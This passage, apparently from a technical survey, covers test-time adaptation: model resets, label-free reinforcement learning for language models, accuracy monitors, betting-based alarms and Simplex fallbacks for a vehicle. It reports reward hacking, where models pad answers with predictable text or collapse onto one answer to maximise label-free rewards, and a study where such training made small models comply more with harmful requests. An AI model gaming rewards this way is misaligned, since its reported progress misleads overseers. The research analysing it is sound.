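If adaptation was helping, a reset makes the model worse until it has adapted again. Lim and colleagues measured this for RDumb by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with accuracy over the ten batches after it. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, and the rest raised it by an average of 4.32 points. Across all resets, accuracy initially fell by about two points on average. RDumb's benefit came later, from avoiding collapse.

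After a harmful reset, RDumb needed an average of 214 batches to return to its earlier level, counting 1,000 batches when it never did. ASR lost an average of 2.50 points and took 32 batches to recover, though 38% of its resets were harmful.

At ten images a second, 214 batches of 64 take about 23 minutes, and 32 batches take about three and a half. With a fixed reset schedule, the drop in accuracy can come at any moment, including at a busy junction in fog. A reset triggered by a detected change comes just as the vehicle enters new conditions. The old updates may be of little use by then, but the vehicle still drives through the first minutes of fog with only the source model's accuracy.

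An operator could schedule resets for when the vehicle is parked, although the model would then start each trip unadapted. Another option is to start a second copy from the source weights, let it adapt in the background on the same images, and switch to it after a few hundred steps. This would avoid most of the drop in accuracy but require roughly twice the computation while both copies run. It would still limit accumulated errors, provided that each new copy starts from the source weights and the program retires the old copy on time.

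## Language models that train on their own answers

Language models can also update their weights without labels. The methods here mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each output a reward and changes the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. For a maths problem, the reward is normally 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Without a known solution, the program has to compute the reward from the model's own outputs.

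### Rewarding confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so the entropy formula works as it does for image classes. If Hₜ is the entropy at position t of an answer with T tokens, token-entropy minimisation uses the reward

r = −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

As with images, a confident wrong answer scores as well as a confident right one. With text, the model can also raise its reward by adding predictable tokens to the answer. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 1.0. If the model then repeats a phrase for 900 more tokens, with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to about 0.11. The reward, which is the negative of this average, rises from −1.0 to −0.11, although the answer itself is the same.

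*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five label-free rewards by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems. The two rewards based on entropy led to repetitive text. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer instead made the model's answers too short, because longer answers usually have a lower total probability. At a probability of 0.9 per token, an answer of 10 tokens has a total probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens only 0.00003.

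### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in a paper of the same name. TTRL uses majority voting, which compares only the final answers, not the individual tokens.

1. Sample several answers to the same question (64 in the main experiments).
2. Extract the final result from each answer and take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
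3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
4. Update the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

In the simplest version of step 4, each answer's influence on the update depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question.

Suppose the correct result is 12, and eight sampled answers give 15 five times, 12 twice and 10 once. The pseudo-label is 15 and the average reward is 0.625. Each answer of 15 has an advantage of +0.375, and each of the other three has −0.625. The update therefore makes the wrong result, 15, more likely and the correct result, 12, less likely.

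The next table shows what happens if 15 keeps winning the vote and each update multiplies its odds by 1.5, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Updates so far | Probability of answering 15 | Expected votes out of eight | Chance that 15 gets at least five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 5.0 | 65% |
| 1 | 71% | 5.7 | 83% |
| 2 | 79% | 6.3 | 93% |
| 3 | 85% | 6.8 | 98% |

Once all eight answers agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer changes the weights. The model then gets no signal that could correct it, as with a fully confident image classifier.

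At the start of training, chance still affects the vote, and the answer 15 would get fewer than five votes in about a third of fresh samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that resampling may change the label for some questions, and that the field has no formal account of when such labels are reliable.

*Co-RL* (2026) analyses votes between a correct and an incorrect answer. Training tends to raise the probability of the correct answer if it is above one half and lower it if it is below. At exactly one half the two tendencies balance, but any small deviation grows. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards one, whether or not that answer is correct. He et al. prove a similar result by assuming that the winning answer never changes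 during training, which is more realistic when each vote uses many samples.

### Gains on fixed test sets

Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL separately to three sets of maths problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after training for four of their models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
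| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, the 7B model scored nearly as well with TTRL as with reinforcement learning on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved that model's results on the others, so it had not just memorised answers to the test questions.

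These were fixed test sets. The model trained on the 30 AIME questions 80 times, without the solutions, before being tested on them. A deployed model would have to answer each question before training on it, as Tent does with images. Zuo and colleagues leave continuously arriving data to future work.

TTRL helped on AIME 2024 even though most pseudo-labels were wrong at first. With the 7B model, only 37% were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those that true labels would have given. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of wrong answers, since the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's outputs.

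Suppose that the eight answers are 15 twice, the correct 12 once, and five different wrong results. The pseudo-label, 15, is wrong, but the five other wrong answers rightly get a reward of zero, so five of the eight rewards are correct, compared with one of eight in the earlier example. This figure overstates the quality of the signal, because the wrong answer 15 still has an advantage of +0.75 and the correct answer −0.25, so the update still favors the wrong answer over the correct one.

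The gain probably depends on how updates from one question affect the answers to others, just as Tent's gain from adapting to misclassified images depended on how those updates affected other images. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) sets out to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace checked answers. According to its review of earlier research, it is still unsettled when label-free training works.

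### How long the gains last

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on fixed sets of maths problems and tested it on other problems. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with true labels kept improving the model. At the usual 16 problems per update, the peak came before the model had seen the whole set once.

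The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model produced nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This is the language-model version of class collapse, and it gets the maximum reward because all the sampled answers match.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- Stopping early worked if they held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with true answers to find the peak.
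- Taking the pseudo-labels from the original model, instead of the one in training, kept training stable with similar accuracy. This is equivalent to a fixed teacher.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems allowed three passes without collapse. The size of the majority in the original model's votes was enough to identify these problems, so this needed no labels.

When they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 instead, accuracy levelled off and did not collapse. They suggest that the model soon gave the same answer to each question every time, which left nothing to drive further updates. With a large dataset, new problems keep producing updates.

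He and colleagues tested this effect of dataset size by giving Qwen3-1.7B-Base 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 32 problems per update. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while its agreement with the true answers fell. Three repetitions of the 32- and 512-problem runs reproduced these results. Each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set, but most came up only once in the largest, which is closer to what a deployed model would receive. The stability of TTRL on small test sets is therefore weak evidence that it would be stable on a stream.

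They also tuned five label-free rewards separately on the full DAPO set. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they found, the decline came after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

To see whether training corrects mistakes, researchers trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original top answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In another test, they chose 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but the model's accuracy on two other sets of problems still rose. Learning from wrong answers can therefore improve a model on other problems, at least for a few hundred updates on a small set.

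The number of safe updates also varies between models. With settings chosen to speed up the decline, the rewards for seven models lost nearly all agreement with the true answers after 14 to 195 updates, depending on the model. He et al. propose this number as a label-free measure of how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning, but calculating it as they define it requires the true answers.

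*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports large differences between models on fixed datasets. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had specialised maths training, remained stable during prolonged training with majority voting. Even this model collapsed after about 200 updates when rewarded for confidence.

Several newer methods are designed to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. A strict threshold would reject a five-to-three vote, but it could still accept a wrong answer that gets seven votes out of eight, as EATA's filter accepts confident errors.

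### Strengthening other behaviour

A deployed language model receives many kinds of request, and majority voting can strengthen its other responses as well as its maths answers. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026), five small models trained with TTRL on a fixed dataset that mixed AMC problems with harmful requests, which a safe model should refuse. The harmful requests came from three collections, and another model judged the responses to similar requests outside the training data.

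The share of harmful responses fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed the same in one, and rose from 82% to 94% in the other. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour is already dominant.

One of their results shows that "dominant" can't just mean "most common". Qwen-0.5B responded harmfully to 74% of the requests in one collection before training and to none afterwards. Khattar and colleagues' explanation for the stronger effect on refusals also fits this case. TTRL took the last token of each response as its answer, and refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while the endings of harmful responses vary widely. A minority of refusals can therefore win the vote, so the increase in safety was partly an unintended effect of how TTRL counted votes.

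The harmful requests also reduced the benefit for maths in every combination. In eight of the 15 combinations, accuracy ended below the frozen model's, sometimes only slightly.

When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions to the maths problems instead of the harmful requests, the effect was more worrying. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Harmful responses: before → after | Maths: frozen | Maths: TTRL on maths only | Maths: TTRL on the mixture |
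|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 38 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 25 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 22 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3B | 4 → 20 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 3 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

All five models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, although nobody had tried to make them do so. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following ordinary instructions made them more compliant in general. Harmful responses changed little in most tests when the models trained only on maths problems. An operator who checks only accuracy on the intended task could miss this damage.

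### Adaptation on changing streams of text

A fixed set of questions can't show what happens when the kind of text changes. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a changing stream of text, but its model, XLM-RoBERTa, finds answers in a given passage and doesn't generate text. The results are therefore more relevant to the image methods in earlier sections than to TTRL.

Liu and colleagues built streams of seven and eleven question-answering tasks, each in three orders. The tasks included questions that had typing, speech-recognition or translation errors, questions that were in Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, and questions that came from web searches or trivia. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over the three orders.

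| Method | 7 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 52.5 | 55.9 |
| Tent | 32.3 | 21.3 |
| CoTTA | 49.1 | 29.1 |
| SAR | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| SoTTA | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| Ranked entropy minimisation | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| CTTA-T | 54.0 | 57.7 |

All five earlier methods did worse than the frozen model on both stream lengths. The frozen model did slightly better on the longer streams, but the adapted models did worse, particularly Tent and CoTTA. Task order also mattered. On the eleven-task streams, Tent scored 36.0% in one order and 8.3% in another.

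CTTA-T uses a student model and a teacher model. It runs the teacher several times with random parts switched off, uses the agreement between runs to adjust uncertain predictions, and discards predictions with little agreement. It also mixes more of the student's weights into the teacher when the text differs more from earlier text. This speeds up adaptation but could be risky, since pseudo-labels are often least reliable just after a large shift.

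Finally, CTTA-T restores a random part of the teacher's weights to their source values at each step. The method averaged 55.9% over all six streams with this restoration and 47.6% without it, compared with 54.2% for the frozen model. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a version of XLM-RoBERTa that had extra training for robustness. Without restoration, CTTA-T again did worse than the frozen model, scoring 55.7% compared with 58.5%, but it scored 59.4% with restoration.

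## Detecting harm without labels

Without labels, an operator can only infer harm from the images and the models' outputs.

### What disagreement can and can't reveal

Suppose the operator runs the frozen model alongside the adapted one, and their predictions differ on a share d of the images. The effect of adaptation on accuracy is

adapted accuracy − frozen accuracy = (share that only the adapted model gets right) − (share that only the frozen model gets right)

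Both shares include only images on which the models disagree, so the difference between the shares must lie between −d and +d. Unlabelled images are enough to calculate d, but not to locate the difference within that range.

In an example with 1,000 images and a disagreement rate d of 10%, the adapted and frozen models agree on 900 images and are right about 800 of those. On the other 100, the adapted model predicts "pedestrian" and the frozen model predicts "cyclist".

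| True class of the 100 disputed images | Adapted model correct | Frozen model correct | Effect of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 900 | 800 | +10 points |
| Half and half | 850 | 850 | none |
| All cyclists | 800 | 900 | −10 points |

The pixels, predictions, entropies and weights are the same in every row, so any calculation that uses only these gives the same answer for each. Collecting more unlabelled images makes the estimate of d more precise but doesn't help to choose between the rows.

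In their reset method, Lim and colleagues take a high d as a sign that the data has moved far from the source, but d can also be high because adaptation has corrected many mistakes.

An operator could cap d, for example by going back to the frozen model's predictions when disagreement on recent images exceeds 10%. This would limit both the average harm and the average benefit to about ten points. Tent raised accuracy on the hardest CIFAR-10-C condition from 27.1% to 67.0%, so it must have changed at least 39.9% of the predictions. A 10% cap would have prevented about 30 points of that 40-point gain.

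The cap also applies only to the average over all images. If 1% of the vehicle's camera images show cyclists, an adapted model could misclassify all of them with a d of only 1%.

### Why some assumption is always necessary

In the example, we might assume that pedestrians in fog still look more like pedestrians in clear weather than like cyclists in clear weather. If so, comparing the disputed figures with the training data would help to identify them. Assumptions like this often hold, which is why adaptation works at all, but unlabeled foggy images can't confirm them.

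Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied adaptation by a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test data. They concluded that success depends on similarities between the two distributions, and examined which assumptions a learner needs. Two of these are that the training and test inputs have similar distributions, and that some classifier available to the learner has a low error on both sets. The operator can check the first assumption with unlabelled images, but needs labels from the new conditions to check the second.

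The problem is hard even under strong assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, assumes that the source and target are closely related and that a small set of classifiers contains a perfect one for the target. The number of samples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger. The paper also describes settings in which most of these samples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data provably helps when the right assumptions hold.

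Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, with only labelled source data and unlabelled target data, identifying a model's accuracy on the target is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor there. Any method that estimates accuracy in this situation therefore relies on assumptions about the shift from source to target, whether or not its designers state them.

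Garg and colleagues also proposed a method that learns a confidence threshold and estimates accuracy as the share of unlabelled images on which the model's confidence exceeds it. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if the threshold is 0.8 and a collapsed model gives every image a 0.99 probability of "pedestrian", the estimated accuracy is 100%.

### Estimating the accuracy of an adapted model

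*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) is designed to estimate the error of models that adapt. It runs the adapted model once normally and ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The estimated error is the share of dropout predictions that differ from the normal one.

To see why this can work, suppose that 70% of a large set of models would label an image "pedestrian" and 30% "cyclist". Two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If 70% of the images with this split really show pedestrians and the rest show cyclists, a model drawn at random is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42.

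The equality assumes that the model and its dropout versions behave like independent draws from the same training process, and that the split between their predictions matches the true class frequencies. The first assumption is doubtful because dropout versions of one network share most of its mistakes. Lee and colleagues themselves suggest that another estimator failed because it compared models from a single learning process. The second assumption fails during class collapse, when all versions confidently give the same wrong answer and the estimated error approaches zero.

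To correct for this, AETTA multiplies the estimate by a factor that grows as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes:

estimated error = disagreement × (E / E_max)⁻³

Here E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its largest possible value. If the vehicle's two-class model averages 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist", the factor is about 9.7, so a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 48%. That estimate may be about right for a model close to collapse, but it is a false alarm for an accurate model in a street full of pedestrians. If the dropout versions agree on every image, the estimate stays at zero whatever the factor.

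The next table shows how many percentage points several estimates were from the true batch accuracy when a ResNet-18 adapted to 15 corruptions in a row.

| Estimator | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | EATA, CIFAR-100-C | SoTTA, ImageNet-C | Average of six methods, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.3 | 76.6 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 11.0 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 26.2 |
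| AETTA | 5.9 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 |

Average confidence was a poor estimate of accuracy for Tent and EATA on CIFAR-100-C, because both had collapsed. AETTA tracked their falling accuracy well, and Lee and colleagues report that its estimates were on average 19.8 points closer to the true accuracy than those of the alternatives. But its average error on ImageNet-C was nine points, which is too large to tell whether adaptation has gained or lost five points, and it has no bound on its error for a particular batch.

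Lee and colleagues also reset the model whenever the last five estimates were lower than the five before them or one estimate fell below a fixed minimum. These resets improved accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 8.7 points for resets at the true changes in conditions. But SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, which had not been failing, each lost between 5.0 and 6.0 points, presumably because the resets removed useful updates.

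### Alarms with a limited rate of false alarms

Other methods raise an alarm when there is strong evidence that the error has increased, rather than estimating accuracy at each moment. Most build on a test from Podkopaev and Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) for the easier case where the true labels arrive.

The test computes an upper bound on the model's error on source data and a lower bound on its average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a given probability. This limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the model runs. If the test used an ordinary 95% confidence interval and checked it after every batch, it would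 eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. They used labelled source data to choose a threshold at which the second model flags most serious errors with few false flags. After deployment, they subtracted the false-flag rate measured on source data from the share of inputs flagged, and used the result as a lower bound on the share of serious errors.

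For example, suppose the second model wrongly flags 2% of clear images. If it flags 30% of images in fog, the method gives a lower bound of 28% on the share of serious errors, before subtracting a margin for chance. This bound is valid only if false flags are no more common in fog than in clear weather. If the second model flags 20% of the images in fog even though the classifier gets them right, the true share of serious errors could be as low as 10%.

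Under that assumption, Amoukou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm probability stays below the chosen limit. They acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets of tabular records, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and later years, 1.9% of its alarms were false, but it detected 48% of the harmful shifts. However, they designed the method for a fixed model. Adaptation changes which images the classifier gets wrong, so a second model trained on the old errors may no longer flag the images that the classifier misclassifies now.

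### Monitoring the error of a model that keeps changing

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) extended the approach to adapted models. Its monitor flags an image when the adapted model's uncertainty, one minus its top probability, exceeds a threshold. Because adaptation changes the scale of the uncertainties, the monitor sets a new threshold after each update by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images.

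The false-alarm guarantee requires, on average over the stream,

false flags in service ≤ false flags on source data + missed errors in service

This condition is weaker than the assumption Amoukou and colleagues need, because errors the monitor misses can offset extra false flags. Schirmer and colleagues found that it held in nearly all their tests, apart from small violations early in some streams. It failed throughout for the frozen model under severe noise, where the threshold stayed fixed. An operator can't check the condition without labels from the stream.

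The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method on severely noisy ImageNet images, and raised none on unshifted images. It also detected a class collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by giving Tent a very high learning rate. This was difficult to detect because the collapsed model was itself producing the uncertainties. The labelled source images probably made detection possible. A model that predicts "pedestrian" for every image also misclassifies most of the source images, so the monitor lowers the threshold until it flags nearly every image. A model that still classified clear images well but failed in fog would be harder to catch this way.

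For two methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty varied so little between images that the alarm based on it failed under severe shifts. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class prototype worked better, so the right signal depends on the adaptation method.

The tests allowed a total false-alarm probability of 20%, which is high for an alarm that would take a vehicle out of service. The monitor compares the adapted model's error with the source model's error on source data, so in heavy fog it may raise an alarm even though the frozen model would do even worse, or raise none even though the frozen model would do better.

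The third is that the error is averaged over all batches since deployment. Suppose a model has had an error of 10% for 100,000 batches and the alarm threshold is 15%. If the error jumps to 60%, the average takes another 11,111 batches to reach 15%, even with perfect labels and no margin for statistical uncertainty. At ten images a second and 64 images per batch, that is almost 20 hours. Restarting the average every hour would shorten the delay, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues accept that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful.

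### Betting on the entropy

Another kind of test treats monitoring as a fair betting game. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) describes a program that starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the entropies of incoming images differ from those of source images.

For each image it computes u, the share of source images with a lower entropy. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, and its average is 0.5. The program then updates its money S:

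S ← S × (1 + ε(u − 0.5))

The stake ε, between −2 and 2, must be fixed before the image is seen. If fog raises the entropy so that u is always 0.8, a stake of 1 multiplies the money S by 1.3 per image, and S passes 20 units after 12 images. If nothing has changed, the game is fair and S is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of S ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20.

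This guarantee needs only unlabelled source images, to estimate the distribution of entropies. But it covers changes in entropy, and Schirmer and colleagues object that such a change may or may not come with a loss of accuracy. The three rows of the disagreement example have identical entropies, so this test can't tell them apart either. It also uses only the average of u, so it could miss a shift that makes half the predictions much more confident and the other half much less.

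Bar and colleagues also use the test to steer adaptation. Their method moves the entropy towards its distribution on source images rather than minimising it, assuming that a corruption doesn't change an image's correct label. In a toy example with two bell-shaped classes, shifting all the data made entropy minimisation collapse to one class, while entropy matching restored the original accuracy. When the data hadn't shifted, entropy matching left the classifier almost unchanged. But if the method matches the entropies, the test's money stops growing whether or not the predictions are correct, so the same signal can't serve as an independent check on the adaptation.

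### When a monitor shares the adapter's errors

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests what happens when one stream of errors drives both the adaptation and the monitor. (This is a different Han from the one who led the work on ranked entropy minimisation.) The task is forecasting, and the true values arrive after a delay. The adapter learns from these values, so it is not fully unsupervised, and its monitor has better information than a label-free monitor would.

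They used three frozen forecasting models on five public data series, including weather, electricity and traffic. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, and the adapter learns a scale and an offset for each of the 96. The monitor ranks every new error score among earlier ones to get a value p, which is small when the error is unusually large. It then averages 19 betting strategies, one of which multiplies its money by

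0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The alarm threshold is 20 units, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm should be at most 5%.

That guarantee requires exchangeable scores, meaning every order of the same scores is equally likely. If the scores are independent, the probability of two consecutive values of 0.01 or less is 1 in 10,000. But forecasts issued one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so one unusual target value raises 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues prove that such scores aren't exchangeable, even if the model is exactly right. In their simplified case, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, which is about 0.99 for neighbours and falls to zero at 96 steps.

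To measure the effect, they simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps in which nothing changed and applied the textbook form of the test. At most three runs should have crossed the threshold. The ranges below come from repeating the test with different random tie-breaks.

| Source of the error scores | Independent labels | Overlapping labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model, no learning | 2–3 of 60 runs crossed | 58–59 of 60 |
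| Learning adapter | 1–2 of 60 | 54–55 of 60 |

The overlap alone was enough to cause nearly all the false alarms, with or without learning. Using only every 96th score removes the overlap and restores the guarantee for the correct model, though not provably for the learning adapter.

On the real series, the monitor fired in all 135 runs without injected errors. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since real weather and traffic change. But the frozen models' errors also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, so learning wasn't necessary for the alarms there either. Using only every 96th score reduced the share of crossings from 63–67% to 3% or 4%.

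The response an alarm triggers can also do damage. In this system, an alarm made the filter treat its earlier estimates as less certain and learn faster for 50 steps. After one brief disturbance in the weather data, the version with the alarm diverged in every repetition with two of the three forecasting models. With the third, its final error was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 for the version without it. Removing only the sudden increase in uncertainty avoided most of the damage.

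The monitor also missed real changes. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the adapter absorbed it within 96 steps. A change detector that used the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and raised none in matching runs without a change. When the same detector used the adapter's errors, it raised no alarms in 45 runs. If the adapter has corrected for the change, its low error accurately reflects its current performance. But an operator would still want to know that a sensor had drifted or that the model was working in untested conditions, and the frozen model's errors retained evidence of the change for at least 2,000 steps.

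The adapter rarely helped under realistic conditions. When it received the true values immediately, which is impossible in practice, it had lower error than the frozen model in 12 of 15 combinations of model and data series. With two realistic kinds of delay, its error was higher than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 evaluations, with a median increase of 34% for one kind and 60% for the other. A different published adapter improved on the frozen model in all 12 combinations outside the weather data, although its inputs differed too much for a fair comparison. The losses are therefore stronger evidence against this adapter than against adaptation in general.

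The problem with the guarantee probably affects image monitors too. The tests by Schirmer et al., Amoukou et al. and Bar et al. all assume independent data, but a camera that takes ten images a second can record the same cyclist in dozens of consecutive frames. Using one frame every few seconds would reduce the dependence but delay the alarm.

### What a few labels add

Disagreement alone can't show which of the two models is more accurate, but an operator can find out with few labels. Images on which the models agree don't affect the difference in accuracy, so annotators can ignore them. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error on that difference when d is 10%, in the least favourable case.

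| Labelled images | Chosen at random from all images | Chosen at random from disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.2 points | ±2.0 points |
| 400 | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 point |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 points | ±0.6 points |

A hundred labelled disagreements are as informative as 1,000 images chosen at random, because only about 100 of the 1,000 would be disagreements.

The betting test also works with these labels. It starts with one unit of money and, for each labelled disagreement that only one model gets right, multiplies the money by 1.4 if that model is the frozen one and by 0.6 if it is the adapted one. As long as the adapted model is at least as likely as the frozen one to be right each time, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. If the frozen model is right 70% of the time, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 36 labels. When d is 10% and one of the two models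 is right in every disagreement, this is an accuracy loss of four points, which is too small for AETTA to detect reliably. The labelled frames need to come from separate situations, because 36 frames of the same cyclist are not independent evidence.

The same labels can improve the model. Cygert and colleagues and Li et al. used them to choose adaptation settings, as described earlier. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) derived the best way to weight a small labelled sample from new conditions against a large one from the source. The weighting depends on the two sample sizes, the difference between the distributions and the complexity of the set of classifiers. The resulting error bound is at least as tight as the bound for using the new labels alone or weighting the two samples equally.

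However, labels for a moving vehicle usually arrive late. At ten images a second and one update per batch of 64, an adapting model goes through 13,500 updates a day. If annotation takes a day, the evaluation applies to weights that are 13,500 updates old. It would still apply to a frozen model, because its weights don't change.

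## Runtime assurance with a frozen fallback

An operator who can't tell in time whether an adapted model has gone wrong can still try to limit the damage. Runtime assurance lets an unverified component run a system only while a simpler, verified component could still take over safely. Most research on runtime assurance concerns controllers, which turn measurements of a system's state into commands such as braking or steering.

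The unverified component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

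### How the Simplex architecture works

Simplex is a common form of runtime assurance. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system is running. At each time step, it works as follows:

1. The unverified component, for example a neural network, proposes a command.
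2. A monitor predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If the verified fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the system carries out the command.
4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes control. This is the switching rule.
5. The fallback keeps control until the state satisfies a return rule, which demands a wider margin than the switching rule. In the original version, the unverified component stayed off until someone re-enabled it.

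The system has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the fallback can avoid every future accident, and a car with weaker brakes has a smaller safe set.

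Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the condition formally. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system carries out command a in state s, and let β(s) be the fallback's command in that state. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

The monitor must switch to the fallback whenever the proposed command a would give

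f(s, a) ∉ R

If the system starts in R, it stays there, because every command either has passed the monitor's check or comes from the fallback, which keeps the state in R by definition.

This proof doesn't assume anything about how the unverified component chooses its commands, so the component's weights could change after every step without affecting the guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues list this as an advantage of runtime assurance, since engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. The proof does assume that the monitor receives the true state and that f describes the real system accurately.

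### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². If t is the delay before the brakes act, including the time that the monitor needs, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a now stands for the deceleration. Braking alone takes 22.5 metres.

| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Stopping distance |
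|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 24 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 30 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 52.5 m |
| 160 s | 2,400 m | about 2,420 m |

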